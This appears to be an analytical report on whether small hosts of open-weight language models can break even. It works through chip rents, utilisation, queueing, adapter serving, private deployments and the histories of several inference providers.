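Newer chips have enough memory for much larger models. A B200 has 180 GB, so two can hold Qwen3.5's 397 billion weights at four bits each. In November, SemiAnalysis put the cost of serving Qwen3.5 with 8,000-token prompts and 100 tokens a second per user at 4.4 cents per million tokens on B200s and 6.9 cents on a GB200 rack. A small operator that wants to serve a capable model at a competitive cost will usually do better with a model of this size than with R1 or K3.

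### Cheaper chips

Large operators pay less for each hour of chip time, whichever model they serve. SemiAnalysis estimates that an H100 costs a very large cloud company $1.17 an hour to own and run. The median listed rent is $3.92, more than three times as much, although a host can rent the same chip for $1.79 from a less established provider. Renters pay more partly for the flexibility to stop renting, which leaves the cloud company with the risk that nobody will want the chip next year.

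This disadvantage multiplies the earlier one. If a small host pays three times as much per chip-hour as a large one and needs three times as many chip-hours per token, each token costs it nine times as much. For a model that fits on one chip, the small host's only disadvantage is the higher chip price.

The largest operators can also buy newer equipment. The SGLang team got 13,386 output tokens a second from each chip in a GB200 rack, 4.8 times as many as from each of its H100s, according to LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025). SemiAnalysis puts the cost of such a chip at $1.86 an hour for a large cloud company, so decoding alone would cost about 4 cents per million tokens. A small host with three-year-old H100s has to compete with prices based on the cost of running the newer racks.

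### Steadier demand

A large operator can also keep its chips busier. If requests arrive independently, the number in progress typically varies by about the square root of its average. To handle all but the busiest few per cent of moments, a host that averages 16 requests in progress needs room for about 24, or 50 per cent more than its average, while a host that averages 10,000 needs room for about 10,200, or 2 per cent more.

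Serving customers in several time zones evens out the difference in demand between day and night, but size alone does not. Suppose a host's customers in Europe need 100 chips by day and 20 at night, and its customers on the other side of the world need the same at opposite hours. Two hosts serving one region each would need 200 chips in total, and on average 40 per cent of them would be idle. One host serving both regions would need only 120, all of them always in use.

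DeepSeek used its spare nodes for research and training when demand was low, so its serving cost covered an average of 226.75 nodes, although it needed 278 at the peak. A host with no research of its own would have paid for all 278 the whole time, or 23 per cent more for the same tokens.

### Engineering

The cost of running a model on the same chips can vary by multiples depending on the setup, according to *Tokenomics, behind the scenes* by Umans, a company that hosts Kimi K3. Engineers can therefore make a large difference to cost by tuning the setup, and a large operator can spread their pay over far more tokens than a small one.

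Suppose a host pays two engineers a total of $500,000 a year to run a pair of nodes like those in the SGLang test. If the nodes are half busy, they generate about 135 billion tokens a year, and the engineers add $3.70 to the cost of each million tokens, more than the hardware does. At DeepSeek's volume of 168 billion output tokens a day, fifty engineers paid at the same rate would add 20 cents per million.

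Free software narrows this gap. Shan and colleagues report that work on DeepSeek V4 took thousands of engineering hours, and that most of the improvements went into SGLang and vLLM, which anyone can download. Better software alone raised the throughput of B200s from 300,000 to nearly 500,000 tokens a second per megawatt in about six weeks. On AMD's MI355X, throughput rose more than a hundredfold in the first month, from a level too low for practical use.

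A host with few engineers can wait for such improvements, but until they arrive it either pays more per token or misses the weeks when interest in a new model is greatest. Some improvements also stay private. DataCenterNews reports that, according to Nvidia, the host Baseten got up to 50 per cent more tokens a second by making its own changes to the free software it uses for V4 Pro. That lowers its chip cost per token by up to a third compared with a host that uses the public version.

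## When a small host breaks even

A host breaks even in a month if

price × tokens sold ≥ hardware + staff and overhead

Competitors selling the same model limit the price, and most of the costs stay the same whether or not anyone sends a request. The host's result therefore depends mainly on how many tokens it sells. The utilisation it needs follows from the same condition:

utilisation needed = monthly costs ÷ (price × monthly capacity)

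If the answer is above 100 per cent, the host loses money even when every chip is full.

### A large model on eight-chip nodes

Owning Yuan and Long's node of eight H100s costs $21 an hour, or $15,330 in an average month of 730 hours, with the purchase price spread over two years. Renting costs about the same. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives the average price in actual deals in mid-October, which comes to about $22 an hour for eight chips.

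At $2 per million output tokens, the host must sell about 7.7 billion tokens a month, an average of about 2,900 per second, to pay for the hardware alone. The host could hardly charge more for R1, because DeepSeek charges about $2 off-peak for V4 Pro, which is newer and more capable.

Whether a node can produce 2,900 tokens a second depends on its software and the number of customers. At this price, the 270 tokens a second that Yuan and Long's node produced for 16 users would bring in $1,400 a month, and the 620 it produced for 100 users would bring in $3,300. With the SGLang team's software, each node in a heavily loaded pair produced about 4,300 tokens a second, so a host using it would break even at 68 per cent utilisation. The host needs both nodes to hold R1's weights, so its hardware costs $30,660 a month.

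Customers also pay for input. Suppose they send two input tokens for each output token, and the host charges 67 cents per million input tokens, a third of the output price. The host then earns $3.33 per million output tokens, including the charge for input. In the SGLang test, separate machines processed the prompts, but a host with only two nodes has to do that work on the same chips that generate the output. If an input token takes a third as much chip time as an output token, in line with Epoch AI's estimate of relative costs, the two nodes can generate only 5,160 output tokens a second instead of 8,600. The extra revenue and the extra work cancel out, so the host still needs 68 per cent to break even.

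Cached input helps more, because the server has already done most of the computation for it. Doubleword's cheapest rate for V4 Pro is 7 cents per million cached tokens. If customers also sent ten cached tokens for each output token at that price, the host would need only 56 per cent to break even. However, the long conversations that produce so much cached input take up memory, so the server can handle fewer users at once.

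An engineer who works half-time on the service, at a full-time cost of $250,000 a year, adds $10,400 a month. This raises the utilisation needed to break even, without cached input, from 68 to 91 per cent. Hardly any host could keep its chips that busy. A host that could charge $4 for output and $1.33 for input would need 45 per cent.

### How rents and token prices change the result

The next table repeats the calculation for the pair of nodes and the half-time engineer at several current rents. R1 needs connected nodes, and Runpod's *GPU Cloud Pricing* lists a higher rate for chips in those than for separate ones.

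| Price of an H100 per hour | Utilisation needed at $2 for output | Utilisation needed at $4 for output |
|---|---|---|
| $1.79, from the provider Lium | 69% | 35% |
| $2.74, average in October deals | 94% | 47% |
| $3.26, median for reserved chips | 107% | 54% |
| $3.92, median without a commitment | 124% | 62% |
| $4.79, Runpod's connected nodes | 147% | 73% |

Doubling the token price halves the utilisation needed to break even. Rent has a slightly smaller effect because the engineer's pay stays the same. Renting chips at the median of $3.92 instead of the cheapest ones more than doubles the rent but raises the utilisation needed by only 79 per cent.

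Hosts charge about $4 for V4 Pro. OpenRouter's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813* lists output prices mostly between $3.96 and $5, but one host charges 75 cents after an 81 per cent discount. At 75 cents, the pair would lose money even when full and rented at the lowest price in the table. The $4 column is also optimistic, because V4 Pro is larger than R1 and needs more hardware, and few customers would pay V4 Pro's price for R1.

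In *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (2026), Phillips found that token prices fell over 2026 while chip rents rose. A host that rents its chips therefore earns less per token and pays more for hardware. The average price per token fell 83 per cent between early January and mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026). Some of that fall probably comes from customers switching to cheaper models, so a host selling the same model all year may have seen a smaller one.

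In August, DeepSeek raised the output price of its smaller V4 Flash from 28 cents per million tokens to $1.32 at peak times and half that off-peak, according to Fortune (2026). This gave hosts selling V4 Flash much more room to make a profit, though they couldn't have planned on it.

### A smaller model on one chip

With a smaller model, the hardware is cheap and the engineer becomes the main cost. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b, with 20 billion weights, fits on a single RTX 5090, a gaming card with 32 GB of memory. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (Knoop and Holtmann, 2026) reports 4,844 output tokens a second on one card serving 64 requests at once, each with about 256 tokens of input and 256 of output. A card kept at that load for a month would generate 12.7 billion output tokens and process as many input tokens.

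Sarı gives a median rent of 72 cents an hour for this card, while Runpod charges $1.39. The token prices come from overfeed.news' *OpenRouter in November 2026* (2026), which recorded OpenRouter's price list every day. At the end of October, gpt-oss-20b cost 1.8 cents per million input tokens and 9 cents per million output tokens. A month later, those prices were 7.5 cents and 30 cents.

| | October's token prices | November's token prices |
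|---|---|---|
| Monthly revenue from a full card | $1,370 | $4,770 |
| Utilisation needed to pay the rent at 72 cents an hour | 38% | 11% |
| Utilisation needed to pay the rent at $1.39 an hour | 74% | 21% |
| Half-busy cards needed to pay the engineer too, at 72 cents | 65 | 6 |
| Half-busy cards needed to pay the engineer too, at $1.39 | No number is enough | 8 |

At November's prices, a hobbyist who works unpaid could cover a card's rent by keeping it busy three hours a day. To pay the engineer, a host needs six cards, each busy half the time, which together process about 76 billion tokens a month, including input. If each customer buys 2.5 million tokens a month, like the developer in the earlier example, the host needs about 30,000 customers. At October's prices, it would need more than ten times as many customers.

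Long prompts also make it harder to break even. With prompts of about 8,000 tokens, Knoop and Holtmann got only 320 output tokens a second from the same card. If each answer is 512 tokens long, a fully used card earns $1,260 a month at November's prices, mostly from input tokens. To pay the rent, the host needs 42 per cent utilisation if the card rents for 72 cents an hour, and 80 per cent if it rents for $1.39.

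Such price changes are common for open-weight models. overfeed.news counted 252 price changes on OpenRouter in November, 242 of them for open-weight models. Half of the 252 changes returned a model to a price it had had in the previous 30 days. Llama 3.3 70B's output price rose from 32 cents per million tokens in October to 79 cents by the end of November. At November's median rent, Epoch AI's estimate puts the cost of serving a model of this size at 53 cents per million output tokens when the chips are fully utilised. Counting output alone, a host paying that rent would have lost money on every token in October, but by the end of November it would have broken even at 67 per cent utilisation.

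### Why small hosts have idle chips

Demand varies over the day. DeepSeek (2026) now charges half price outside peak hours, and APIYI (2026), which resells access to models, lists the peak hours as 9 a.m. to noon and 2 to 6 p.m., Chinese time. Suppose demand in those seven hours is twice as high as in the other 17. A host with just enough chips for the peak can then sell at most 65 per cent of its capacity. If its customers use the service only in office hours, eight hours a day on 20 days a month, the limit is 22 per cent.

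Even in busy hours, a host needs spare capacity for random peaks in demand, and a small host needs proportionally more of it than a large one. Suppose a server can handle a fixed number of requests at once, and any that arrive when it is full have to wait.

A formula by the telephone engineer Agner Erlang gives the share of customers who wait. It assumes that requests arrive independently and that answers vary in length. The next table shows how busy a server can be if the host wants no more than 5 per cent of customers to wait. The last column also accounts for the daily pattern, in which demand halves outside the seven peak hours.

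| Room for answers | Average number in progress at the peak | Utilisation at the peak | Utilisation over the whole day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 5% | 3% |
| 8 | 3.9 | 48% | 31% |
| 80 | 65 | 81% | 52% |
| 800 | 752 | 94% | 61% |

An H100 running the earlier model with 32 billion weights has room for 80 users with short conversations, but only eight with long documents. A host serving long documents on one such chip would therefore sell less than a third of its capacity, while a host with a hundred chips could sell about 60 per cent. The formula slightly overstates the waits, because a half-empty chip finishes each answer sooner. A host can also accept longer queues. If one customer in five waits, the server with room for eight can be 65 per cent busy at the peak.

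Offering more models makes the problem worse. Suppose a host has an average of 65 requests in progress, all for one model on one H100. If it instead offers ten equally popular models, each on its own H100, each chip averages 6.5 requests and its utilisation is 8 per cent. The host sells the same number of tokens but pays ten times the rent.

A host can sometimes avoid this by offering variants of one model. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that customises a model for a particular task, and many adapters can share one copy of the main weights. Knoop and Holtmann ran three adapters on a model with 8 billion weights, choosing one at random for each request. A single RTX 5090 produced 1,683 tokens a second for 64 simultaneous requests, compared with 4,678 without adapters, but they attribute most of the gap to longer prompts. They did not test the dozens of adapters that a real service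 might need.

### Owning, renting and reselling

A host can reduce the cost of idle hours by choosing how it pays for its chips. The next table compares the monthly cost of one H100. The rents come from different providers, so the differences are approximate.

| Arrangement | With no customers | Busy around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Own the chip | $1,820 | $1,920 |
| Rent it under a longer contract | $2,380 | $2,380 |
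| Rent it by the hour and leave it on | $2,860 | $2,860 |
| Rent it by the second | $0 | $4,300 |
| Resell another host's service | $0 | No chip, but the wholesale price of every token |

When a host buys a node, nearly all its costs are fixed for years, and only electricity varies with use. At Yuan and Long's price of $350,000, buying a node becomes cheaper than renting eight chips at the median hourly rate after about 16 months, if the host would otherwise have rented them the whole time. Compared with renting at Lium's price, buying takes three years to become cheaper. Cooling, repairs and interest, which these estimates leave out, would make both periods longer.

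A longer rental contract fixes the cost for its full term. Sarı's median price for reserved H100s is 17 per cent below the median without a commitment, so a contract saves money if the host would use the chip more than 83 per cent of the time. Monthly terms are not always cheap, as the hosting company IONOS charges $3,990 a month, or $5.47 an hour, for a dedicated server with an H100 or H200.

Hourly rent becomes a variable cost if the host returns chips it doesn't need, but the host may be unable to rent more when it needs them again, as in the shortage from February to April. On 5 November, Sarı could confirm that chips were available for only 30 per cent of H100 listings.

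Renting by the second makes the cost vary with use, without the operator having to switch servers on and off. Runpod calls this service Serverless and charges $5.89 an hour for an H100 on it, compared with $4.39 for ordinary rental. Serverless is therefore cheaper than renting a chip continuously if the chip would be in use less than about 75 per cent of the time. If the busy hours are predictable, ordinary rental is cheaper still, because Runpod lets customers stop a rented chip at any time. Running a service for 160 hours a month would cost $702 with ordinary rental and $942 with Serverless.

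Slow starts can wipe out the saving from per-second billing. According to its documentation, Runpod charges for the time a server takes to load the model into the chip's memory, and for the time it waits for another request before shutting down, which is five seconds unless the host changes it. Suppose a request for 1,000 tokens reaches a stopped server with an RTX 5090, which costs $1.89 an hour on Serverless. If loading takes 20 seconds and the answer takes 10, the host pays for 35 seconds, or 1.8 cents. That is $18 per million tokens, about 60 times November's output price for gpt-oss-20b. Per-second billing saves the cost of empty hours, but the host still needs many customers at once so that each read of the weights serves all of them.

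A reseller needs no chips at all. It buys tokens from a developer or another host and breaks even if

(retail price − wholesale price) × tokens sold ≥ staff and overhead

When DeepSeek introduced peak prices, APIYI decided to charge them at all hours. APIYI explained that when DeepSeek runs short of capacity, it buys from BytePlus and Alibaba Cloud, which are more expensive, and resells their tokens without a profit. If APIYI bought everything from DeepSeek, it would earn nothing at peak times and up to $1.98 per million output tokens of V4 Pro at other times. If demand follows the same daily pattern as before, 55 per cent of the tokens fall outside peak hours, so the average would be up to $1.09. Counting output alone, such a reseller would need sales of about $38,000 a month to pay the half-time engineer. It would lose very little money if no customers came, but customers who can wait until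 the evening can buy directly from DeepSeek at half the price.

A reseller that grows may be better off hosting the model itself. At November's prices, a billion input tokens and a billion output tokens of gpt-oss-20b cost $375 in total. Renting an RTX 5090 costs $526 a month, which is cheaper, excluding the cost of the engineer, for anyone who needs more than 1.4 billion output tokens a month and as many input tokens.

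### Two studies of replacing purchased access

A business that uses a model for its own work must also choose between buying tokens and running its own chips. Two studies calculate how soon the chips would pay for themselves.

*A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues, September 2025) compares the cost of running nine open-weight models on purchased chips with the cost of using five closed models at their developers' prices. It calculates the months needed to break even by dividing the price of the chips by the monthly saving, which is what the closed model's developer would charge for the same number of tokens minus the cost of electricity. The table shows four of the paper's models.

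| Open-weight model | Chips | Price of the chips | Months to break even against GPT-5 | Months to break even against Claude 4 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXAONE 4.0 32B | 1 RTX 5090 | $2,000 | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1 A100 | $15,000 | 17.8 | 2.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2 A100s | $30,000 | 30.9 | 3.9 |
| Kimi K2 | 16 A100s | $240,000 | 69.3 | 8.7 |

Pan and colleagues make several assumptions that favour buying chips. They assume that the chips work at full capacity throughout an eight-hour working day, and they leave out staff costs. Kimi K2's chips would replace a GPT-5 bill of about $3,590 a month, a third of the cost of the half-time engineer. Pan and colleagues also assume that two thirds of the tokens are output, which makes the average price of GPT-5 tokens $7.08 per million. On the day for which DeepSeek published its figures, only 22 per cent of tokens were output. With that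 mix, the average would be $3.14, and breaking even would take more than twice as long if the chips processed tokens at the same speed. Chips process input faster than output, which would shorten that time.

Some replacements would also perform worse than the original. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, scored an average of 28 percentage points lower than GPT-5 on the study's four benchmarks.

Knoop and Holtmann's January 2026 study is based on more measurements. They rented three types of Nvidia's consumer cards and tested four open-weight models in 79 configurations, recording speed, delay and energy use. To find the number of days to break even, they used

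days = price of the card ÷ (tokens per day × saving per token)

One paper compares a $2,000 RTX 5090 with OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, which cost 23 cents per million tokens with equal amounts of input and output. At 1 million tokens a day, the card saves about 23 cents a day and takes 8,772 days, or 24 years, to pay for itself. At 30 million tokens a day, it takes 292 days. The payback time is inversely proportional to volume because the card's price is fixed and electricity costs well under a cent per million tokens.

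The card is almost idle in both cases. At the highest speed measured with the smallest model, it could process a million tokens in just over a minute and 30 million in about 36 minutes. A business using only 1 million tokens a day would be buying far more capacity than it needs.

According to the study's summary, the hardware pays for itself in under four months at 30 million tokens a day. This is true compared with using GPT-5 mini, against which the RTX 5090 breaks even in 59 days, but not compared with the cheaper GPT-5 nano. Knoop and Holtmann also leave out the costs of staff, the rest of the computer and the electricity for cooling.

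Breaking even is easier for the businesses in both studies than for a host. Such a business already has a use for the tokens, whereas a host has to find customers. The business also saves the price of a closed model, which includes the developer's margin, but a host can charge only what other hosts charge for the same open-weight model.

Pan and colleagues' A100, running Llama 3.3 70B in working hours, produces 120 million tokens a month. With the study's mix of input and output, a host could have sold them on OpenRouter for about $87 at the end of November. After paying for electricity, the host would need 16 years to recover the $15,000, compared with 17.8 months for a business replacing GPT-5. Running the chip day and night would cut this to about four years, if the host could sell all the tokens. Larger batches would shorten it further, since the chip's 190 tokens a second is slow for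 serving many users.

At GPT-5 nano's prices, a day's output of 30 million tokens from Knoop and Holtmann's card is worth $6.84 after electricity. A business that would otherwise have bought those tokens saves that amount without doing anything more. A host that sold them at the same prices would earn $208 a month after electricity, and would have to use that to pay for the card, its staff and finding customers.

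## What small hosts can charge extra for, and what can end the business

A small host that sells the same tokens as everyone else has to accept the market price, and at that price it rarely keeps its chips busy enough to cover an engineer's salary. It can earn more from customers who want something besides cheap tokens, though large hosts sell most of the same extras.

### Private data and local data

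Some customers care more about where their data goes than about the price. Knoop and Holtmann name data privacy as one of two barriers that keep small and medium-sized businesses from using language models. DeepInfra (2026), a host known for low prices, writes that every security questionnaire has a question about whether the host keeps prompts or answers.

Meta charges $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens for its Muse Spark 1.3 model if the customer's data stays private, according to the investor Tunguz (2026). Customers who let Meta train on their data pay 10 cents and 20 cents. The gap probably reflects what the data is worth to Meta more than what customers would pay any host for privacy, but it shows that private tokens can sell for many times the price of the cheapest ones.

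Deleting prompts costs a host almost nothing, but convincing customers that it deletes them is expensive because it takes contracts, audits and long questionnaires. That work also makes customers slower to leave. Ahmed, Deb and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Democratized Academic LLM Hosting* that universities' privacy officers have to review each new provider separately, so a host that has passed the review has an advantage over a slightly cheaper one that hasn't.

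Keeping data in one country is harder for small hosts to sell as a speciality, because the large cloud companies have data centres in many countries. Public AI, a non-profit host, serves the Swiss model Apertus from Amazon's Zurich data centres. *How Public AI delivers sovereign LLM inference on AWS and Intel*, by Jourdan, Bailón Humpert and colleagues, states that this keeps users' data within Swiss jurisdiction. Amazon also installs its servers on customers' own premises.

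But large companies can be slow to extend their guarantees to a new service. In March 2026 Microsoft added a preview service to its Azure cloud that runs open models with software from the host Fireworks. Activant Capital's *Inference is Accelerating* (2026) notes that Microsoft excluded the preview from its promise to keep European customers' data in the EU, and barred its use with payment-card data. A European host could sell to customers with these needs until Microsoft met them.

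A local host's advantage lasts longer with customers who object to foreign ownership as well as foreign storage. Ahmed and colleagues found that Dutch universities worry about spending public money on overseas services. Grogan argues that governments will want to hold the weights themselves so that no supplier can withdraw the model.

### A private deployment for a monthly fee

Suppose a law firm wants to run a model with 32 billion weights on a chip that no other customer uses. The host rents an H100 under a longer contract for $2,380 a month and charges the firm $5,000. The half-time engineer from the earlier examples, who costs $10,400 a month, looks after ten such customers, so the engineer costs $1,040 per customer. The host makes $1,580 a month from the firm, no matter how little the firm uses the chip.

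The host could instead sell tokens from the same chip to the public. An H100 running this model can generate about 7.15 billion output tokens a month when it handles 80 short conversations at a time. The table uses an assumed price of $1 per million output tokens, excludes revenue from input, and rounds profits to the nearest hundred dollars.

| Utilisation | Host's monthly profit, selling tokens | Host's monthly profit, private deployment | What the firm pays per million tokens |
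|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −$2,700 | $1,600 | $7.00 |
| 18% | −$2,100 | $1,600 | $3.90 |
| 50% | $200 | $1,600 | $1.40 |
| 70% | $1,600 | $1,600 | $1.00 |
| 90% | $3,000 | $1,600 | $0.78 |

The 18 per cent row shows about the most that a customer can use if it works only in office hours and doesn't want its staff to wait. At that level, the host would lose $2,100 a month selling tokens but earns $1,600 from the private deployment. The customer pays almost four times the market price per token because it, rather than the host, pays for the idle nights and weekends. The host gives up the chance of a larger profit from selling tokens above 70 per cent use, but a small host would seldom reach that level.

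The firm could rent an H100 itself for about $2,860 a month, but someone would have to install the model, update the software and deal with failures. If that took a fifth of an engineer's time, it would cost about $4,200 a month, for a total of about $7,000. The host can charge less because it divides one engineer among ten customers. A large cloud company will rent the firm a chip, but it has less reason to spend an engineer's time on a customer worth $60,000 a year.

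The arrangement protects the host only if the two contracts last the same length of time. If the host has rented the chip for a year and the firm leaves after three months, the host has earned $4,740 and still owes $21,420 in rent. The host can avoid this by requiring the firm to sign for the same year, or by renting without a commitment, which cuts its profit to $1,100 a month.

### Fine-tuned models and adapters

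A host can also train an open-weight model further on examples from one trade or language. Buyers include businesses with a narrow, repetitive task, such as filling in insurance forms. A small fine-tuned model may do such a task as well as a much larger one.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, makes this cheap to serve. For each large grid of weights W in the model, training leaves W unchanged and learns two thin grids, A and B. Where the original model would compute Wx from an input x, the customised model computes

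Wx + BAx

If W has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, it contains 25 million weights. With a rank of 16, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, so together they contain 160,000 weights, less than 1 per cent as many. These extra weights are the adapter. *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?* (Kliukovkin, 2026) reports a median rank of 16 across 7,051 public adapters.

The host can add BA to W in advance. Each token is then generated as fast as with the original model, but every variant needs a full copy of the weights. The host can instead share W among customers and compute BAx separately for each one. This adds computation to every token but lets customers with different adapters share a batch.

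Suppose 50 customers each have their own variant of the 32-billion-weight model and average one request in progress. If the host runs a separate copy for each customer, it needs 50 H100s, which rent for $2,860 a month each. If the variants share the base model's weights, each one adds an adapter of about 0.4 GB, so two H100s can each hold 25 adapters and still have room for about 60 conversations. The monthly rent per customer falls from $2,860 to $114.

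Sharing a server among adapters saves less in practice, partly because the server can't reuse text it cached for one adapter with another, even if both customers send the same instructions. Tran and Yu (2026) point out in *EpiLoRA* that adapters take a growing share of the time per token as developers store the main weights in fewer bits, because the adapters' computations don't speed up. Their software reduced the time per token by up to 24 per cent for a single adapter. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) found that adapters of different ranks slow one another down when they share a server.

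Published tests show less clearly how well the method works with hundreds of paying customers. Kliukovkin reviewed 62 systems for serving adapters, and among the 47 that stated how many adapters they tested, the median main experiment used only 20. How often customers use each adapter also matters, because the host can keep a busy one in the chip's memory and load a rare one on request. In Kliukovkin's sample, the top 1 per cent of adapters received 30 per cent of downloads, but downloads are a poor measure of use. Kliukovkin found no public record of language-model requests that identifies which adapter each request used.

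Serving adapters is not much of a speciality in itself. Cloudflare's *Running fine-tuned models on Workers AI with LoRAs* announced the feature in April 2024, and according to Plushcap's *Announcing Serverless Multi-LoRA*, Together AI lets customers run hundreds of adapters at the price of the base model. The large specialists may even be better at it. According to Activant Capital's interviews, they are about 10 per cent faster than free software on unmodified models, and their advantage is larger on fine-tuned ones.

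Fine-tuned models do not guarantee a high price either. Activant Capital reports that they account for 95 per cent of the tokens Fireworks sells. Fireworks has annualised revenue of about $1 billion and says it processes 25 trillion tokens a day, so it earns roughly 11 cents per million tokens. Most of those tokens are probably input, which is cheap, but the average is still low.

A small host therefore has to charge for making the adapter. It can make a good one if it knows the customer's trade, has good examples to train on and can tell a right answer from a wrong one. A large host could hire people with that knowledge, but a market of a few hundred dental practices or one regional language may be too small to justify hiring them. The small host can also attract customers by letting them take their adapters with them, which Fireworks does not, though this makes it easier for them to leave.

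### Speed, reliability and overnight work

Some customers pay for faster answers, especially programmers and companies whose own users are waiting. Synthetic, a small host that sells subscriptions to open-weight models, offers a mode that is up to twice as fast and uses a customer's allowance twice as quickly.

Doubling the price for faster output often doesn't cover the extra cost. In the earlier H100 example, reducing the batch from 80 users to 8 doubled the speed from 34 to 69 tokens a second but raised the cost per token fivefold. A host can profitably charge double only if it gets most of the extra speed from better software or has chips to spare. Customers who want the highest speeds will go to companies with special chips, such as Groq and Cerebras, which keep the weights in very fast memory on the chip. Yuan and Long calculate that holding DeepSeek-R1 would take about 1,700 Groq chips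 or nine Cerebras systems, far beyond a small host's budget.

Sacra's *GPU Clouds Adding Managed Inference APIs* notes that customers also pay for reliability, but providing it costs a small host more relative to its size. A host with one server needs a second to keep its full capacity when the first fails, which doubles its hardware cost, while a host with 100 servers can keep just two or three spares.

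Overnight batch work suits a small host better, because it uses chips that would otherwise be idle. In *Chasing Cheap Tokens*, Dborin lists making training data and processing large numbers of documents among its uses, and says most providers already offer about 50 per cent off for batch work. At that price, a host would gain little by renting chips only for this purpose, unless they are cheap consumer cards, which Dborin recommends.

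A host could also run batch jobs on a chip reserved for a private deployment. If the law firm let the host use its chip for 12 hours a night, and the host filled half of that time with batch jobs at 50 cents per million tokens, it would earn about $900 a month to share with the firm. Many firms would refuse, since they are paying to have the chip to themselves.

### Selling a product instead of tokens

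Token prices matter much less to a host that builds the model into a product. Suppose a company sells software that drafts letters for dental practices at $50 a month per user, and each user needs 5 million tokens a month at $1 per million. The tokens cost $5, a tenth of the subscription price. If the market price of tokens halves, a host that sells them loses half its revenue, but the software company saves $2.50 per user each month.

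The product has its own costs, including programmers, salespeople and support staff. A consultancy that sets up models for clients has fewer fixed costs, but its income grows only as fast as its staff. In both businesses, customers pay mainly for knowledge of their work, which a general cloud company doesn't have.

Such a company may not need to host a model itself. With 1,000 users, the software company needs 5 billion tokens a month, which it could buy for $5,000. Running its own chip would save at most a few thousand dollars, less than the cost of a half-time engineer. Owning or renting chips makes sense if customers insist on privacy or if volume is much higher.

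### What happened to some real hosts

Synthetic began as a free test service. It said its founders started charging when one of them ran low on money, so until then he had been subsidising the customers. Synthetic kept adapters loaded at all times for customers who paid by the token, but it passed requests for the largest DeepSeek models on to Together AI, and told customers so at the time.

In February 2026 Synthetic raised its main subscription from $20 to $30 a month. Sulat's *The real cost of cheap AI inference* quotes the company's explanation (Sulat earns credit for referring customers to Synthetic). The company said it had been losing money on subscriptions and had expected growth to end the losses. But customers used more than it had forecast, popular open models got bigger, and when subscriptions quadrupled, it had to raise prices to stay in business.

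Synthetic's token allowances now depend on the model. The same monthly allowance covers 7.32 billion tokens of gpt-oss-120b or 120 million tokens of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so customers can no longer multiply the company's costs by switching to a larger model. Synthetic has not published its revenue or profit. Chutes, another low-priced host, had a similar problem. According to Sulat, some of its subscribers used up to 324 times what they paid for, and Chutes limited them to five times that amount.

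Lambda, a much larger company that rents out chips, also tried selling tokens. It advertised its service as the cheapest of its kind, according to VentureBeat's *Lambda launches inference as a service API claiming lowest costs*. Lambda closed the service on 25 September 2025. One customer complained on Lambda's forum that they got only half a month's notice after spending the summer building on it.

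Sacra's *No side quests for Lambda* (2026) explains that Lambda wanted the chips for multi-year training contracts, which are more predictable. It estimates that the company's annualised revenue was $760 million at the end of 2025, up 79 per cent from a year earlier. Lambda also raised $1.5 billion from investors. The closure of the token service shows that Lambda expected to earn more from the same chips elsewhere, but it doesn't prove that the service lost money.

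Sacra's *DeepInfra Compute Ownership Advantage* describes DeepInfra's low token prices as a way to find customers for private deployments and long contracts. DeepInfra also raised $107 million in its latest funding round. A small host without such contracts or funding has to match prices that DeepInfra can partly treat as a marketing expense.

Several other hosts have been bought. ABI Research's *The battle for AI inference stack control* lists Cloudflare's purchase of Replicate, Nvidia's of OctoML and Lepton AI, and Mistral's of Koyeb. A sale can make money for the founders even if the host never made a profit, so these deals are weak evidence that hosting is profitable.

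Published margins are rare. Sacra's *Wafer sells inference efficiency* gives 50 per cent as a plausible gross margin for Wafer, a host that rents its chips and uses better software to get more tokens from them. At that margin, a host would need $20,800 in monthly revenue to pay the half-time engineer. But the margin is an outside estimate for a company with unusual technical skill.

### Threats a host can and cannot hedge

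A better model can take away most of a host's demand within weeks. The host usually loses little, because it can load the new model onto the same chips if it fits. If the new model is much larger, the host needs more hardware to keep the same customers, as Synthetic found. It can protect itself by renting chips for short periods and by selling customers a set amount of chip time without promising which models will fit. Adapters are riskier because they work only with the base model the host trained them on, so the host has to train and test them again when it moves to a new one.

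Price cuts do the most harm to hosts that charge by the token. If the price in the law-firm example fell from $1 to 50 cents, a chip at 70 per cent utilisation would go from a profit of about $1,600 a month to a loss of $900. A fixed monthly fee only delays the damage until the contract ends, when the customer will compare prices again. Renting chips helps only by letting the host leave the market cheaply. Meta already charges customers who share their data 20 cents per million output tokens, which is less than gpt-oss-20b cost on OpenRouter at the end of November.

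Chip rents are easier to hedge, because the host can fix them by contract. If it rents the chip that serves the law firm without a commitment and the rent rises by a third, as contract prices for H100s did in early 2026, its profit falls from $1,100 a month to about $150. A one-year rental contract prevents this but leaves the host overpaying if rents fall. The host could also tie the customer's fee to the rent, though a customer who wants a predictable bill may refuse.

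A host that buys chips also risks them losing value before it has recovered their cost. If it buys Yuan and Long's $350,000 node and plans to recover the money over two years, it still has $175,000 to recover after the first. If customers have moved to cheaper, newer chips by then, neither renting the node out nor selling it may bring in that much. DSHR's Blog (2026) notes that the large cloud companies have assumed longer and longer lives for their servers since 2020, except Amazon, which shortened its estimate in 2025. Spreading the cost over more years lowers the yearly expense in the accounts but doesn't make an old chip earn more. A small host is safest renting chips, or having the customer buy the hardware and pay the host to run it.

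Dependence on one customer is the hardest risk for a small host to avoid. Suppose a host rents out ten private chips at $5,000 a month each and makes a monthly profit of $15,800, but one client pays for four of the chips. If that client leaves and the host can return the four chips to its supplier, its profit falls to about $5,300 a month. If it can't return them, it loses $4,200 a month. The host can remove most of this risk by requiring the client to give notice that matches the length of the host's own rental contract, unless the client goes bankrupt.

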